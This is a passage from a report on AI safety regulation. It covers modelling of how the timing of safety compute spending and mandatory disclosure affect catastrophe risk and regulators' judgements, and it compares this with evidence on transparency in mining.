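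Gan's model, which has one regulated developer and no rivals, shows how the reported share of compute spent on safety can mislead even when it is accurate. In a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, spending 14.8% of compute on safety throughout, instead of 5%, lowers the chance to about 58%. A plan that costs customers the same amount, but starts with more than a third of compute in safety and then reduces the share to 5%, lowers it to 51%, because safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. A regulator who saw only the later reports would think the developer with the better plan was neglecting safety. The percentages follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the point about timing does not depend on their exact size.

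The same model gives a reason to report shared work separately. Gan supposes that a regulator must fix the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. If safety work does not also advance capability, this ignorance raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points, compared with the best choice an informed regulator could make from the same options. If safety work does advance capability, the increase can reach 5.9 points in the main case. Learning in advance whether safety work advances capability would eliminate this increase, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

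None of these models has companies choose their safety spending knowing that they must publish it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) outlines two simulations that come closer, but does not run them. One would make developers reveal how they divide their research. In the other, a developer would promise a future level of safety investment, and a regulator would check later and penalise a broken promise. The developer could promise too much, promise too little to be safe, or make a commitment that others believe.

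The evidence that transparency raises real spending therefore comes mainly from mines, where the figures measured harm and someone other than the owners collected them. The argument that transparency rewards display relies more on reasoning about incentives than on measured behaviour at AI companies. If a law required reports only from developers above a certain size, researchers could compare them with smaller developers, much as registered mine owners were compared with unregistered ones, but with a handful of companies instead of 151.
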